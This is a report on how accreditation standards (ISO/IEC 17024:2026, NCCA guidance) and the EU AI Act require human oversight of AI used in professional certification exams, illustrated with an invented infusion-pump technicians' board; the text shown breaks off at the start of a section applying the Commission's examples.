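# Human oversight of AI in professional certification programs

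## How professional certification works and where AI enters it

In professional certification, an organisation assesses whether a person can do a particular job competently and, if so, issues a certificate. Welders, crane operators, financial planners and information-security specialists hold such certificates. Some certifying organisations now use artificial intelligence (AI) to draft examination questions, score answers, monitor candidates during the examination and sort applications. Human oversight means that the organisation assigns qualified people to check the AI systems' output and gives them the power to correct a result or stop a system. The difficulty and importance of this oversight vary considerably between stages of certification.

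### Certification, licences, degrees and training certificates

A certification body is an organisation that assesses people against a set standard of competence and certifies those who meet it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2026) published the third edition of ISO/IEC 17024, the international standard for these bodies, in March 2026. A certification body works from a certification scheme, a set of rules for one occupation that specifies the competence required, what applicants must have done beforehand, and how the body will assess their competence. ISO defines competence as the "ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results", so the body assesses what applicants can do now, regardless of where they learned it.

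A licence comes from the state, and practising without one is illegal. Certification is usually voluntary in law, although employers may insist on it. ISO notes that governments can require it too. Where they do, losing the certificate has much the same effect as losing a licence. A degree records that someone completed a course of study and does not lapse, whereas certified people must normally show periodically that they are still competent. Certification is most easily confused with the certificate that a training provider gives out at the end of a course. *Considerations When Creating a Certification Program* (Association of Test Publishers, 2023) distinguishes certification from a certificate programme, which provides instruction and ties the certificate to the learning outcomes of that instruction.

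Almost anyone can set up a certification body, so employers and regulators look to accreditors for a sign that a body does its work properly. An accreditor examines the certification body's procedures and the evidence that staff follow them, but does not examine candidates. In the United States, the National Commission for Certifying Agencies (NCCA) accredits certification programmes against its own standards, and the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) accredits certification bodies under ISO/IEC 17024. Accreditors in different countries also need to recognise one another's work. The two international associations that promoted this recognition have merged into the Global Accreditation Cooperation, with a launch set for January 2026, according to the AIQI Consortium, a membership group concerned with AI and conformity assessment (the checking of products, organisations or people against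 a standard).

### The people and the examination

The examples from here on use an invented certification body with invented figures. The Infusion Pump Technicians' Board ("the Board") certifies the technicians who maintain the pumps that deliver drugs to hospital patients. Each year it receives 4,400 applications and admits 4,000 people to its examination, of whom 3,000 pass. The examination has 100 multiple-choice questions worth one mark each and four written case answers worth five marks each. A candidate needs 84 of the 120 marks to pass.

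Subject-matter experts, here working pump technicians, write or review the questions. Psychometricians, who specialise in measuring knowledge and skill, use statistics to check whether a question separates strong candidates from weak ones and whether this year's paper is as hard as last year's. Proctors, whom ISO calls invigilators, supervise the examination on site or over a video link. They guard against cheating but do not assess the candidate's competence. An examiner who knows the field scores answers that require judgement.

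All of them work towards an examination that is valid, reliable and fair. In a February 2025 draft of the standard, ISO (2025) defines validity as evidence that an assessment measures what its designers intend. A question on the history of the infusion pump is not valid, because knowing the answer does not help anyone repair one. Reliability is the consistency of scores across dates, places, examiners and versions of the examination. A technician who earns 90 marks in March should earn about 90 in June from a different examiner. The published edition defines fairness as an equal opportunity for success for every applicant, candidate and certified person. Taking marks off a correct repair plan for clumsy English is unfair if the job does not require polished English. The passing standard is the score at which the body considers a candidate competent enough to certify, which is 84 out of 120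 for the Board. Subject-matter experts commonly set it by judging how a technician who is only just competent would do on each question.

### One candidate, from application to appeal

Testing programs have used computers for decades, but much of that use falls outside the subject of this report. NCCA's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Certification Programs* (April 2025) excludes adaptive tests, in which the computer picks each question based on previous answers, and software that assembles tests automatically, because these programs follow predefined rules. The distinction is not entirely clear, since the guidance counts rule-based expert systems as AI, along with machine-learning models and large language models (the technology behind chatbots). The guidance lists ways certification bodies might use AI but does not report how many do.

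AI may shape a certification exam for hospital equipment technicians long before a candidate applies. The certification board first carries out a job analysis, a study of what technicians do at work, and AI can condense the survey responses into a draft list of tasks. A language model can then draft questions, with answer options and a proposed correct answer for each, or translate existing questions. NCCA also mentions software that analyses past results and suggests a change to the passing standard. At this stage, the output is a draft or a suggestion, and experts have time to review it before it affects any candidate.

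Petrie first asks the chatbot on the Board's website whether her two years in an army workshop count as experience. NCCA wants a disclaimer that chatbot replies are not official decisions. Even so, if the chatbot tells an eligible technician that she does not qualify, she may never apply, and there will be no refusal for anyone to review. Petrie does apply, sending proof of her experience, and can ask for an accommodation, such as extra time because of a disability. Until the Board accepts her application she is an applicant, because ISO uses "candidate" only for someone who has met the application requirements. In *Implementing a Locked-Down Generative AI Model to Establish Validity, Reliability, and Fairness*, Krishna (2024), writing as ANAB's vice-president for credentialing, lists application management among the processes that increasingly use AI. Here, an AI system would typically recommend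 admitting the applicant, refusing her or asking for more documents.

She sits the examination at home. A system compares her face with the photograph on her identity document and reports whether they match. During the examination it may also produce a flag, a notice that something, such as a second voice in the room, could point to misconduct. The Board's system flags 200 of its 4,000 sessions a year. Afterwards, other software searches the answers for suspicious patterns, such as two candidates making the same unusual mistakes. Testing companies call this data forensics. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2025) published one testing expert's forecast that remote proctoring would keep driving investment in AI for identity checks and cheating detection. A flag alone does not establish misconduct, so a person has to look at the recording and decide what happened.

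Scoring the multiple-choice questions takes no AI, because a computer only has to compare each answer with the key. Petrie gets 70 out of 100. A scoring model then gives her four written answers a preliminary score of 13 out of 20, which brings her to 83, one mark short of passing. An examiner might well have given the same answers 14. The e-Assessment Association, a membership body for digital testing, notes media reports that several national and professional testing programmes have piloted AI-supported marking. It also describes prize-winning projects that combine automated marking with structured human moderation.

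The certification decision is a separate step after scoring, in which someone at the Board confirms that the candidate meets every requirement of the scheme. Under ISO's draft, the certification body may not outsource this decision, and nobody who examined or trained the candidate may make it. AI can recommend a decision here too, based on a file that other AI systems have partly filled with the eligibility check, identity match, and preliminary score. A person who approves the recommendation without opening the file provides no check on it, and reviewers could easily be tempted to do this with 3,000 passes a year, nearly all of them routine.

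If Petrie had earned the extra mark, she would face recertification some years later, when the Board checks that she is still competent. ISO's draft lists evidence a certification body might weigh, including professional development, work records, structured interviews and a new examination. NCCA foresees AI being used to evaluate portfolios and continuing education. The output is likely to be a recommendation to accept or reject a course the technician has taken, and a wrong rejection would put her current job at risk.

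Petrie has failed by one mark, but she can appeal. ISO defines an appeal as a request by an applicant, candidate or certified person to reconsider a decision about their own certification. A complaint is any other expression of dissatisfaction that calls for a response, and anyone can make one. For example, a hospital might complain that a certified technician signed off pumps without testing them, and the Board could withdraw the technician's certificate. ANAB's *AI and the Revised ISO/IEC 17024*, the announcement of a webinar on the new edition, lists complaints and appeals handling among the areas where AI may affect certification, but doesn't describe the tools. They would probably summarize the case file or draft a reply. If Petrie objects that a machine misread her third answer and the summary omits this, the person deciding her appeal may never consider it.

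### What an error costs

A certification body can fail a competent person or certify an incompetent one. If Petrie is competent but fails, she loses the post or pay rise that depended on the certificate and has to pay for another attempt. An accusation of cheating would harm her more than a low score because it would stay with her. Certifying an incompetent person harms people who had no part in the examination. If a technician who cannot calibrate a pump sends it back to the ward, a patient may receive the wrong dose. In the draft's annex of principles, ISO makes the certification body responsible for certifying only people who demonstrate competence, and attributes the value of certification to public confidence.

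Raising the passing standard certifies fewer incompetent people but fails more competent ones, and lowering it does the opposite. Only a better examination or better scoring reduces both kinds of error at once. Competent people who fail have a reason to appeal, but nobody appeals against a certificate they did not deserve. A certification body that relied on appeals alone to find its mistakes would therefore see only the wrongful failures, and might conclude that its AI is too harsh when it is just as often too lenient.

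The reach of an error also depends on the stage. A false flag in a proctoring system harms one candidate. But if a language model drafts a question with the wrong option marked as correct, and the expert reviewers miss it, all 4,000 of the Board's candidates answer a flawed question. Suppose 40 of them score 83, one below the pass mark. Those who chose the option that is actually correct fail because of the error, and some of those who scored exactly 84 pass because they chose the wrong one. Reviewing a single draft question may take only a few minutes, but it can matter more than reviewing any one candidate's case.

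### How many certification bodies use AI

No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to focus solely on bodies that certify persons. The closest is ANSI's *Preliminary Findings from the Use of AI in Certification of Persons*, for which 31 representatives of ANAB-accredited certification bodies answered four questions at a 2024 conference. About half of the bodies used AI, and three quarters of those used it for less than 5 per cent of their activities. Administrative tasks were the most common use at 70 per cent, followed by question writing at 40 per cent, and job analysis and remote proctoring at 20 per cent each. These percentages must refer to the bodies that used AI, since only about half did, so about three organisations used it for remote proctoring.

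A more recent and broader survey, e-Assessment Association's *AI in Assessment* (2026), reports on 145 responses collected in 2025 from schools, universities, certification organisations and technology vendors. Of the organisations that run assessments, 44.4 per cent used AI in them, 43.1 per cent planned to and 12.5 per cent had no such plans. Professional certification made up 23.6 per cent of this group, but the association gives no separate figures for it. The percentages are consistent with 72 organisations that run assessments and 73 vendors, which would mean about 17 respondents came from professional certification. More than two thirds of the organisations using AI described themselves as just starting out, and about half said that their current use consisted of people using general tools such as ChatGPT in their own work. The most common uses were question generation, automated marking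 and data analytics, while the association's announcement of the report describes candidate identification and invigilation as far less common. Some 40 per cent of the vendors were not very confident, or not at all confident, that clients understood what the products could and could not do.

The lowest estimate comes from an AIQI Consortium survey summarised in ANSI's *AI Adoption in Conformity Assessment*. The survey covered conformity assessment bodies of every kind, including those that inspect or certify things other than people. It found that 21 per cent used AI and another 15 per cent were developing it. Most users applied it to supporting work such as communications, training and scheduling, and ANSI reports that 16 per cent of users applied it directly to conformity assessment. ANSI also reports that 54 per cent of users confined AI to supporting work, which is hard to reconcile with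 the 16 per cent figure because the remaining 46 per cent could have applied it directly.

These surveys show little more than that a sizeable minority of certification bodies, perhaps half, use AI somewhere, mostly for office work and first drafts. Part of the hesitation was about accreditation. The bodies that answered in 2024 listed acceptance by ANAB among their main difficulties, along with test security, accuracy and not knowing how to use AI. The AIQI Consortium also found that a lack of clear expectations from accreditors held back the use of AI in core activities. NCCA's guidance and the new edition of ISO/IEC 17024 both appeared after the 2024 survey, so its figures may well understate present use. Some questions remain open. At ANAB's webinar on the new edition, participants asked how a certification body should document its human oversight, and whether it may use a commercial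 AI tool that it did not help build or train.

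## What accreditors require

Two documents partly answer the remaining questions from ANAB's webinar about commercial tools and documenting oversight. NCCA's April 2025 guidance specifies what AI may do in each function of a certification programme. ISO/IEC 17024:2026 has a single clause on AI, with six short duties, and each certification body has to work out how to meet them. If the Board holds accreditation under both, it needs one set of procedures that satisfies both sets of requirements, which differ in places.

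### How binding the NCCA guidance is

Version 1.1 of NCCA's guidance, released on 2 April 2025, appears to be the current one. It updates the Commentary in NCCA's 2021 Standards. Each Standard has Essential Elements, which a programme must meet, and a Commentary that explains them. NCCA may base accreditation decisions on breaches of the Standards as the guidance interprets them, so a programme that lost its accreditation for ignoring the guidance would formally lose it for breaching a Standard. The December 2024 draft instead required accredited programmes to comply with the document itself to keep their accreditation.

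NCCA's central rule is that AI may assist but never decide. It may identify trends, speed up a process or screen work that people have already produced. It cannot be "the final authority" wherever a function calls for professional judgement, ethical consideration or regulatory compliance, and qualified people must validate every AI-assisted decision. The rule applies to the core of a programme, which includes eligibility rules, disciplinary rulings, exam development and scoring, and the choice of subject-matter experts. Marketing and office administration fall outside it, so the Board could let a language model write its newsletter with very little supervision.

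### Who answers for the AI under NCCA's Standards

Standard 5, on human resources, requires the people who oversee an AI system to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output and apply it appropriately, find and reduce bias and anomalies, and override its recommendations when necessary. The overseer of the model that gave Petrie 13 out of 20 for her written answers would need to know, for instance, that the model tends to mark short answers down. He would have to treat the 13 as an estimate that could easily be off by a mark, which matters a great deal because she is one mark short of passing. He would also look for patterns across candidates, such as low written scores among people who did well on the multiple-choice questions, and he would need the authority to change the 13 to a 14. NCCA does not specify what training or qualifications prepare someone for this. In the December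 draft, it said that people who operate AI systems should receive training on the role and risks of AI, but it left that sentence out of version 1.1.

Standard 2 requires an autonomous board or commission of qualified people to oversee the programme, and AI alone may not hold final authority over policies, governance or certification approvals. The word "alone" leaves room for a board to consult an AI system, provided the members themselves then vote. Under Standard 8, AI cannot independently determine a candidate's certification status. The decision must rest on an examination that meets the Standards, and the programme must document AI-generated decisions for later audit.

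Standard 11 covers conflicts of interest. With AI, the risk comes from how an organisation sets the system up, since NCCA accepts that the system has no financial or personal interests of its own. If the Board's application software moved graduates of one training company to the front of the queue, the Board would need an objective, documented reason for doing so. Standard 11 also has the main rule on vendors. A programme must investigate an AI system thoroughly before choosing it, and it remains accountable for any AI that a vendor uses on its behalf. The Board therefore can't answer a complaint about a false flag by blaming its proctoring company.

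A related rule, in Standard 3, separates certification from teaching. An AI system that helps write study materials must have no access to unpublished questions or scoring rubrics, since a chatbot tutor trained on live questions could reveal them to anyone who asked. Other rules bar programmes from training AI on confidential candidate records unless their own policies explicitly allow it and safeguards are in place. Programmes must also restrict who can use the systems, log what the systems do and audit how they handle confidential data.

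Finally, Standard 23 requires a programme to disclose its AI use to NCCA in its first application, in each five-year reaccreditation application and in its annual reports. The programme must file a separate notice of material change only when AI alters something fundamental, such as its purpose or how it develops and evaluates examinations. If the Board had a language model draft questions and kept its usual panel of reviewers, the annual report would probably be enough. If it also cut the panel because the drafts seemed good, it might have to file a notice, because changes to review processes or expert involvement can count as material.

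### Review everything, or review a sample?

NCCA's Standards 8 and 5 differ on how much people must check. Under Standard 8, qualified people must have "reviewed, audited, and approved" any AI output that contributes to a certification decision before the decision becomes final. Under Standard 5, programmes must audit all types of AI-assisted decision, including favourable ones, but NCCA adds that this "does not require 100% real-time monitoring of every decision". Programmes may periodically check a random or targeted sample instead, but a person must review decisions against candidates before they take effect.

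The Board's 4,000 candidates write 16,000 case answers a year. If an examiner needs five minutes to check the AI's score for one answer, checking them all takes more than 1,300 hours a year, while checking one in twenty takes about 67.

The December 2024 draft helps explain the source of the problem. In it, NCCA required qualified expert reviewers to approve all AI-assisted certification decisions and did not mention sampling. The comment period closed on 10 January. Version 1.1, released in April, added a rule on sampling in Standard 5 but kept the approval requirement in Standard 8.

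One way to reconcile them is to treat approval and audit as different jobs. A person approves each decision before it takes effect, and an auditor later samples the approved decisions to check how well the AI and the approver did. This approach conflicts with Standard 19, on scoring, where NCCA asks for systematic reviews of the scoring process "rather than requiring individual human review of every score", even though a score probably contributes to a certification decision as directly as any AI output does.

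The alternative is to let people approve outputs in batches. A psychometrician checks a sample of the 16,000 scores, investigates anything odd and approves the whole set, and someone at the Board then makes the certification decisions based on those scores. This requires a slightly loose reading of "reviewed", to mean that a person reviewed the set, but it seems the better reading because it leaves all three Standards with some effect. It is much less convincing for the 400 applications that the Board turns down each year. Each depends on one person's documents, so checking someone else's file does little to show whether the refusal was right. A careful programme would write down its interpretation and put it to NCCA before relying on it.

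### The six duties in ISO/IEC 17024

ISO put the final draft of *Conformity assessment — General requirements for bodies operating certification of persons* (2025) to a ballot in November 2025. The ballot closed on 23 January 2026, and ISO moved the text towards publication the next day. The duties described here follow that draft and agree with ISO's public summary of the published edition, which mentions checks on AI output, human oversight, and staff who know how to use the tools. Assessments use the published wording, and the International Accreditation Service, an American accreditor, requires the bodies it accredits to buy a copy of the published edition (IAS, 2026).

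Clause 6.5 applies when a certification body uses AI for any part of the certification process, from application to recertification. The first duty, 6.5(a), is to verify, manage and monitor the AI on an ongoing basis so that it produces the intended results. ISO added the words "on an ongoing basis" after its February 2025 draft, and they mean that a single test at the time of purchase is not enough. A scoring model that agreed with the Board's examiners in 2026 may no longer do so in 2028, after the supplier has updated the model and the Board has written new questions.

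ISO clause 6.5(b) requires the body to validate AI outcomes with subject-matter experts. For the Board, this means a working pump technician, not only a software specialist, must judge whether the AI's output is right. ISO does not specify whether experts must review every outcome or only a sample. The same problem arises from three NCCA Standards combined.

The competence duty, 6.5(c), requires personnel to have the necessary competence in the oversight and use of AI. A general clause on personnel makes this somewhat more concrete by requiring a certification body to specify the competence it needs and keep up-to-date evidence that its people have it. The Board therefore needs a written description of what its AI overseers must be able to do, and a file on each of them.

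The shortest duty, 6.5(d), requires the certification body to "provide human oversight of AI". A note tells readers where to find more information. In February 2025 it cited ISO/IEC 42001, ISO's standard on management systems for AI. In the final draft it cites ISO/IEC 42105, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), which was still a draft in November 2025. ISO/IEC 42105 gives guidance on human control and monitoring of AI for organisations of every type. Notes in ISO standards inform the reader and do not add requirements.

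Under 6.5(e), the certification body must demonstrate that its use of AI is valid, reliable and fair, so an absence of complaints would not be enough. Krishna suggests having a model carry out a study to set the passing score and comparing the result with that of a study by subject-matter experts. If the experts set the passing score at 84 out of 120 and the model set it at 91, the Board would have a good reason not to rely on the model.

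The last duty, 6.5(f), is to disclose the use of AI to any applicant, candidate or certified person who communicates or interacts with it, and to obtain that person's acknowledgement. Petrie would have to be told about the chatbot that answered her question on army experience and acknowledge its use. She probably also interacts with the proctoring system that compares her face with her photograph. It is less clear whether she interacts with a model that scores her answers after she has gone home.

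ISO's February 2025 draft would have covered that case, because it also required a certification body to publish the context and extent of its AI use without waiting for a request. The final draft has no such rule. ISO still requires certification bodies to describe the certification process publicly, including the assessments, and requires their information to be "accurate and not misleading". A candidate could reasonably argue that a description of the scoring is misleading if it leaves out the AI, but this is much weaker protection than an explicit duty to publish.

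### Impartiality, decisions and suppliers

In addition to clause 6.5, a separate rule on impartiality requires a certification body that uses AI for any certification activity to document and demonstrate how it eliminates, minimises or manages risks to impartiality, such as bias. In the published edition, ISO defines bias as the presence of any factors that can unfairly influence certification outcomes. This definition covers more than differences in scores between men and women. For example, a speech tool that handles background noise poorly could bias an oral examination against candidates who live in crowded homes.

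"Certification activity" is also broader than "certification process"; in ISO's February 2025 draft, it includes the whole process and other work. A strict reader could argue that an AI system that summarises a job analysis comes under the impartiality rule but not the six duties, because the analysis is part of developing the scheme, not deciding whether a particular person meets it. Relying on that argument would be unwise. ANSI's *How NIST AI Framework Can be Used for ISO/IEC 17024 Compliance*, written before the new edition, treats job analysis as one of the uses that the requirements cover.

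Other clauses prohibit AI from making the certification decision by implication, though clause 6.5 does not expressly forbid it. A certification body must retain authority over its decisions and may not delegate them. ISO's February 2025 draft also requires the personnel who make them to be competent to determine whether a candidate has met the requirements. Since personnel are individuals by definition, software cannot fill the role. Accreditors read the standard this way. *The New ISO/IEC 17024 and the Future of Competence Certification of Persons*, a presentation by Anastasopoulos for the American accreditor PJLA, lists "No AI-only decisions" among the key expectations, and Krishna wrote in 2024 that AI cannot make certification decisions.

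ISO requires a certification body to have a legally enforceable agreement with each provider of outsourced services. The certification body must also take full responsibility for those services, ensure that the provider is competent and conforms to the standard, monitor its performance, and keep records showing that it has done so. A company that proctors the Board's examinations with its own software and staff clearly provides an outsourced service. A monthly subscription to a general-purpose language model is harder to classify, and few large AI developers are likely to let a small certification body assess their competence.

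### Where the two rulebooks diverge

For a programme accredited under both NCCA and ISO, the most obvious difference is in how they set requirements. NCCA addresses job analysis, question writing, translation, passing standards, proctoring, scoring and recertification individually, and in most cases specifies who must make the final decision. ISO states six outcomes that apply to all of these areas.

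The ISO and NCCA requirements also lead to different results in some places. A note in the published edition of the ISO standard allows AI to supervise an examination if it meets the standard's requirements, whereas NCCA requires human proctors. NCCA also requires programmes to tell the public about AI's role in scoring, which ISO's final draft does not explicitly require. The Board would have to follow NCCA's stricter rule in both cases.

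NCCA and ISO even define AI differently. NCCA includes rule-based expert systems, while ISO's final draft describes AI as an autonomous system that performs functions associated with human intelligence, "such as reasoning, learning and self-improvement". NCCA used almost the same words in December 2024 but later replaced them. Suppose the Board's software rejects every application that shows less than two years' experience. Because it follows a fixed rule and doesn't learn, it may well count as AI under NCCA's definition but not under ISO's. The Board would do well to oversee the software in either case, because a wrongful rejection harms the applicant whichever definition applies.

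### The timetable for the new edition

The Global Accreditation Cooperation has given certification bodies 36 months to move from the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17024 to the new one. IAS counts this period from 27 March 2026 to 27 March 2029, after which accreditors that belong to the international recognition arrangement will no longer recognise accreditation to the old edition. However, EA, the association of European accreditors, gives 1 April 2026 as the publication date, and PJLA (2026) ends its own transition on 31 March 2029.

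| Step | IAS | PJLA |
|---|---|---|
| Applications under the new edition open | 1 September 2026 | 1 September 2026 |
| Applications under the 2012 edition close | 1 September 2026 | 31 December 2027 |
| Accredited bodies declare that they conform | Not in the policy | By 31 March 2028 |
| Transition assessments finish | 27 March 2029 | 31 December 2028 |
| Bodies that miss the deadline | Suspension, then cancellation if not resolved within six months | Suspension of certificates still on the 2012 edition after 31 March 2029 |

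Accredited bodies may have less time than the transition period suggests. Until 31 December 2026, IAS lets a body choose which edition to use in its routine assessments, which implies that routine assessments from January 2027 will use the new one. A body that uses AI and has an assessment due early in 2027 should have its procedures ready by then. PJLA requires a body to declare that it has already made the changes and can show evidence of them, and a false declaration can lead to suspension or withdrawal. ANAB (2026) announced in April that it would issue transition guidance as it settled the details.

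### What assessors are likely to ask for

In the transition assessments, PJLA may review a certification body's documents, interview its staff, observe its work, examine its psychometric evidence and sample its certification records. A policy on AI would satisfy the document review, but the interviews and sampled records would show whether anyone follows it.

ANSI suggests organising the evidence using the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a voluntary method for managing AI risks. ANSI matches the framework's four functions to the duties in clause 6.5 as follows.

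| NIST function | What a certification body would do | Duties in clause 6.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Set up an oversight committee and assign responsibility for choosing, monitoring and validating AI | (c) competence, (d) human oversight |
| Map | Define what each system is for, trace its data, identify risks and tell candidates about it | (b) validation by experts, (f) disclosure |
| Measure | Study validity and reliability, audit for bias and keep the results | (e) validity, reliability and fairness |
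| Manage | Watch for declining performance, revalidate periodically and send anomalies to a person | (a) verification, management and monitoring |

Validation by experts comes under Map, where an organisation describes how it intends to use a system, although checking whether the output is right sounds more like Measure. The placement matters little, since an assessor will check the six duties and not the framework. ISO/IEC 42001 could serve the same purpose. It would give the Board a system of policies, responsibilities and regular reviews for AI in general, but the Board would still have to show that pump technicians had validated the outcomes and that its scores were valid and fair.

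ANSI's checklist of documents covers governance policies, descriptions of each system, studies of validity and bias, monitoring plans, staff training records, and disclosures to candidates. It has a serious gap because it includes no record of what an overseer did in a particular case, such as reading an applicant's army records and admitting her despite a recommendation to refuse her. Without such records, an assessor can confirm that the Board planned to oversee its AI but not that it did. Participants at the ANAB webinar seem to have had this in mind when they asked whether experts' review of questions needs a marked-up copy of each one or only a note in the minutes. A note that experts reviewed 60 questions would hardly help an assessor find out what they had changed.

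Some demands go further than the standard. Anastasopoulos lists a documented risk assessment for each AI tool under clause 6.5, although the clause does not mention one. ISO's February 2025 draft notes, in its part on management systems, that certification bodies need no formal method of risk management. But the draft also makes the use of AI a topic for top management's annual review, so some written account of the risks would be useful anyway. A body accredited by PJLA would be wise to prepare the risk assessments, even if it doubts that the standard requires them.

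Krishna says the evidence should include documents on a model's design, training data and performance, and should show that the training data were not inherently biased towards certain groups. He also recommends "locking down" a model, which means keeping its parameters unchanged during validation and use. He would unlock it at set intervals to update it and run a new validation study. Without the lock, the Board might validate one version of a scoring model and then score candidates with another.

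Commercial tools make this difficult, because a customer of a large AI company usually cannot see the training data and may not control when the model changes. But Krishna also describes a locked model as a black box that people study only through its inputs and outputs, and the Board could study a commercial tool the same way. It could ask the supplier for a fixed version, have the model score answers that the Board's examiners had already marked, compare the scores, and repeat the test whenever the version changed. That would go a long way towards meeting 6.5(a) and (e). It would not produce the documents on training data that Krishna asks for, and it is unclear whether an assessor would accept the test results instead. Krishna wrote before the new clause existed, so his list reflects one accreditor's thinking and does not interpret the published text.

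### Are the rules too general?

A requirement to "provide human oversight of AI" gives certification bodies little guidance. It is unclear, for example, whether one reviewer for 4,000 candidates is enough, or whether a reviewer who has never disagreed with the system counts. ANSI acknowledges that the revision sets out what bodies must achieve but not how. This gives assessors more power to decide what the requirements mean, and they may decide differently. An early example is PJLA's unwritten demand for a risk assessment of every tool. Two bodies with identical procedures could therefore get different results from different accreditors.

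*Governing Artificial Intelligence in Conformity Assessment* (Anastasopoulos, 2026) argues that standards should state only principles. It says ISO's standards for certification and inspection have always regulated outcomes, responsibility, competence and impartiality, whatever the technology, so they already governed AI before any clause mentioned it. Rules for particular technologies would need revising for every new product. ISO also describes the new edition as "future-proof". The standard's history supports this approach, since fourteen years separate the 2012 edition from its successor. Detailed instructions from 2012 on computer-based testing would not have anticipated language models, and instructions for today's models could be just as dated well before 2040.

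Anastasopoulos, who works for an accreditor that has to apply the standard, perhaps makes it sound more settled than it is. ISO would not have needed clause 6.5 if the old principles had been sufficient. But NCCA's twelve pages of guidance do not specify whether a person has to look at every AI score, which suggests that more detail does not guarantee clearer rules.

The standard should set out principles and leave the detail to guidance that accreditors can revise quickly. NCCA went from its public draft to version 1.1 in less than four months. For ISO/IEC 17024, however, little such guidance is public. The IAS and PJLA transition policies set out dates, forms and penalties but do not mention AI. ANAB says its paid course on the ISO revision, taught by Krishna and an ANAB lead assessor, will explain what evidence assessors expect. Accreditors would serve certification bodies better by publishing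 a few worked examples of oversight they had accepted and oversight they had rejected. Until they do, the complaint is justified for expert validation and human oversight, the two duties where the work required could vary twentyfold depending on who interprets them.

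## What the law adds

A certification body can avoid its accreditor's rules on AI by giving up its accreditation, but it must still follow the law. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets detailed human oversight requirements for the systems it classes as high-risk. It is uncertain whether those requirements apply to a body that examines people without teaching them. The United States has no federal statute on AI in examinations, so disability law and various state laws apply.

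The AI Act bans a few practices, allows high-risk systems under strict conditions and leaves most other AI lightly regulated. It divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and a deployer uses the system at work. The Board is the deployer of the proctoring software it rents. If it builds its own scoring model, it is both provider and deployer.

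Annex III to the Act lists the high-risk uses, including four in education and vocational training (point 3): deciding admission, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education suits a person, and detecting cheating during tests. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that the Act also covers providers outside the EU that supply systems there. An American supplier whose software monitors technicians taking an exam in Dublin therefore has to take the Act seriously.

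### Does a body that only examines count?

The Board does not teach, so much depends on what "educational and vocational training institution" means. The fullest interpretation so far is in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which was open for consultation from May to July. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national regulators to follow them. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Commission had not adopted a final version by 20 November. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission promised one by the end of the year.

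There is a good case for including the Board. The European Commission reads "institution" to cover public and private bodies, online or in person, from early childhood to adult education, whether the education is formal or not. It describes evaluating learning outcomes as appraising knowledge, skills and competences against relevant standards, and mentions issuing certificates as one purpose. That fairly describes what the Board does with Petrie's answers. These systems are regulated because they can affect a person's career and ability to earn a living, and that reason applies here too.

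The law covers only summative evaluation, which leads to a grade or qualification, and not formative evaluation, which gives learners feedback so that they can improve. The Board's examination is plainly summative, so this limit does not exempt it. An AI tutor that commented on practice answers would probably be exempt.

The European Commission takes a similar approach to self-study software. Software that students choose to use for themselves is normally not high-risk, but the Commission makes an exception if it leads to "a credential, certification, or a form of validation recognised by the relevant public authorities". Although this exception concerns learning tools and not examining bodies, the Commission gives more weight to the effect of the credential than to the setting in which someone earned it. On that reasoning, a certificate that a health ministry requires of hospital technicians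 would count, and one that only employers value might not.

The guidelines also contain the case against treating certification exams as high-risk. The European Commission writes that a system is high-risk under point 3 only if its intended use is within an educational or training institution, or in the context of one. It describes these institutions as places where people enrol and take part in a course, with a certificate at the end. The Association of Test Publishers calls this a certificate programme and distinguishes it from certification. One of the Commission's examples of a high-risk system monitors "a certification exam", but on behalf of a training institution. Petrie learned her trade in an army workshop and is neither a student nor an apprentice. Annex III is also an exhaustive list, which the Commission can extend only through a formal procedure, so a certification exam is not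 covered merely because failing it does as much harm as failing a degree.

Under the Act's wording, whether a certification program's AI system is high-risk depends on its use. The items on admission, level of education and cheating all refer to institutions, and the item on cheating also refers to students. The item on learning outcomes covers systems that evaluate those outcomes, including when the results are used to steer the learning of people in institutions, but the mention of institutions may apply only to steering. If so, a model that scores written answers is high-risk whoever runs the examination. The Commission seems to read the item more narrowly, because it refers to institutions when it explains what the item covers.

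The Board could reasonably argue that its proctoring and eligibility software is outside point 3, but its argument for the scoring model would be weaker. Both arguments get weaker if a public authority recognises the certificate. They may not help much with bought software anyway, because classification depends on the provider's intended purpose. Proctoring software that a supplier sells to universities is therefore high-risk from the start. The deployer's duties come with using a high-risk system, so the Board would probably take them on by renting the same product. Being outside point 3 would matter mainly for systems built only for certification bodies.

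Point 4 of Annex III, which covers employment and "access to self-employment", is a second possible route. It looks weaker than the first because point 4 is about recruiting people and managing their work, and the Board does neither. However, the European Commission would include independent professionals wherever AI systems "mediate or condition their access to work opportunities", which might cover a self-employed technician who cannot work without the certificate.

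### Why a human reviewer does not change the classification

According to the European Commission, having a person check everything an AI system produces does not take the system out of the high-risk category, though many certification bodies would hope it did. Classification depends on what the system is for. If a model gives an answer 13 out of 20 and an examiner confirms the mark, the system is still for grading. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so if oversight also removed a system from the category, a provider could escape the requirement by promising to meet it.

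Article 6(3) exempts systems on the Annex III list from high-risk classification if they do not materially influence a decision. A provider has to show that the system meets at least one of the conditions listed in the article.

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents or finding duplicates.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a completed assessment without proper human review.
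- It performs a preparatory task before the assessment begins, such as indexing files.

How people use the system matters here only as evidence that its task is preparatory. A system that gives a specific recommendation on a case is not preparatory, even if a person makes the final decision.

The exceptions never apply to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, behaviour or ability to do a task. The European Commission expects systems in education to do this often. A scoring model arguably does it every time it judges a candidate's competence from her answers.

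The provider decides whether an exception applies, but it must document its assessment before the system goes on sale and show it to authorities on request. It must also register the system in an EU database. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the AI Act in July and kept both requirements, but shortened the registration form.

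### The Commission's examples applied to the Board

If point 3 does apply, most of the Board's systems have a close match among the European Commission's examples.

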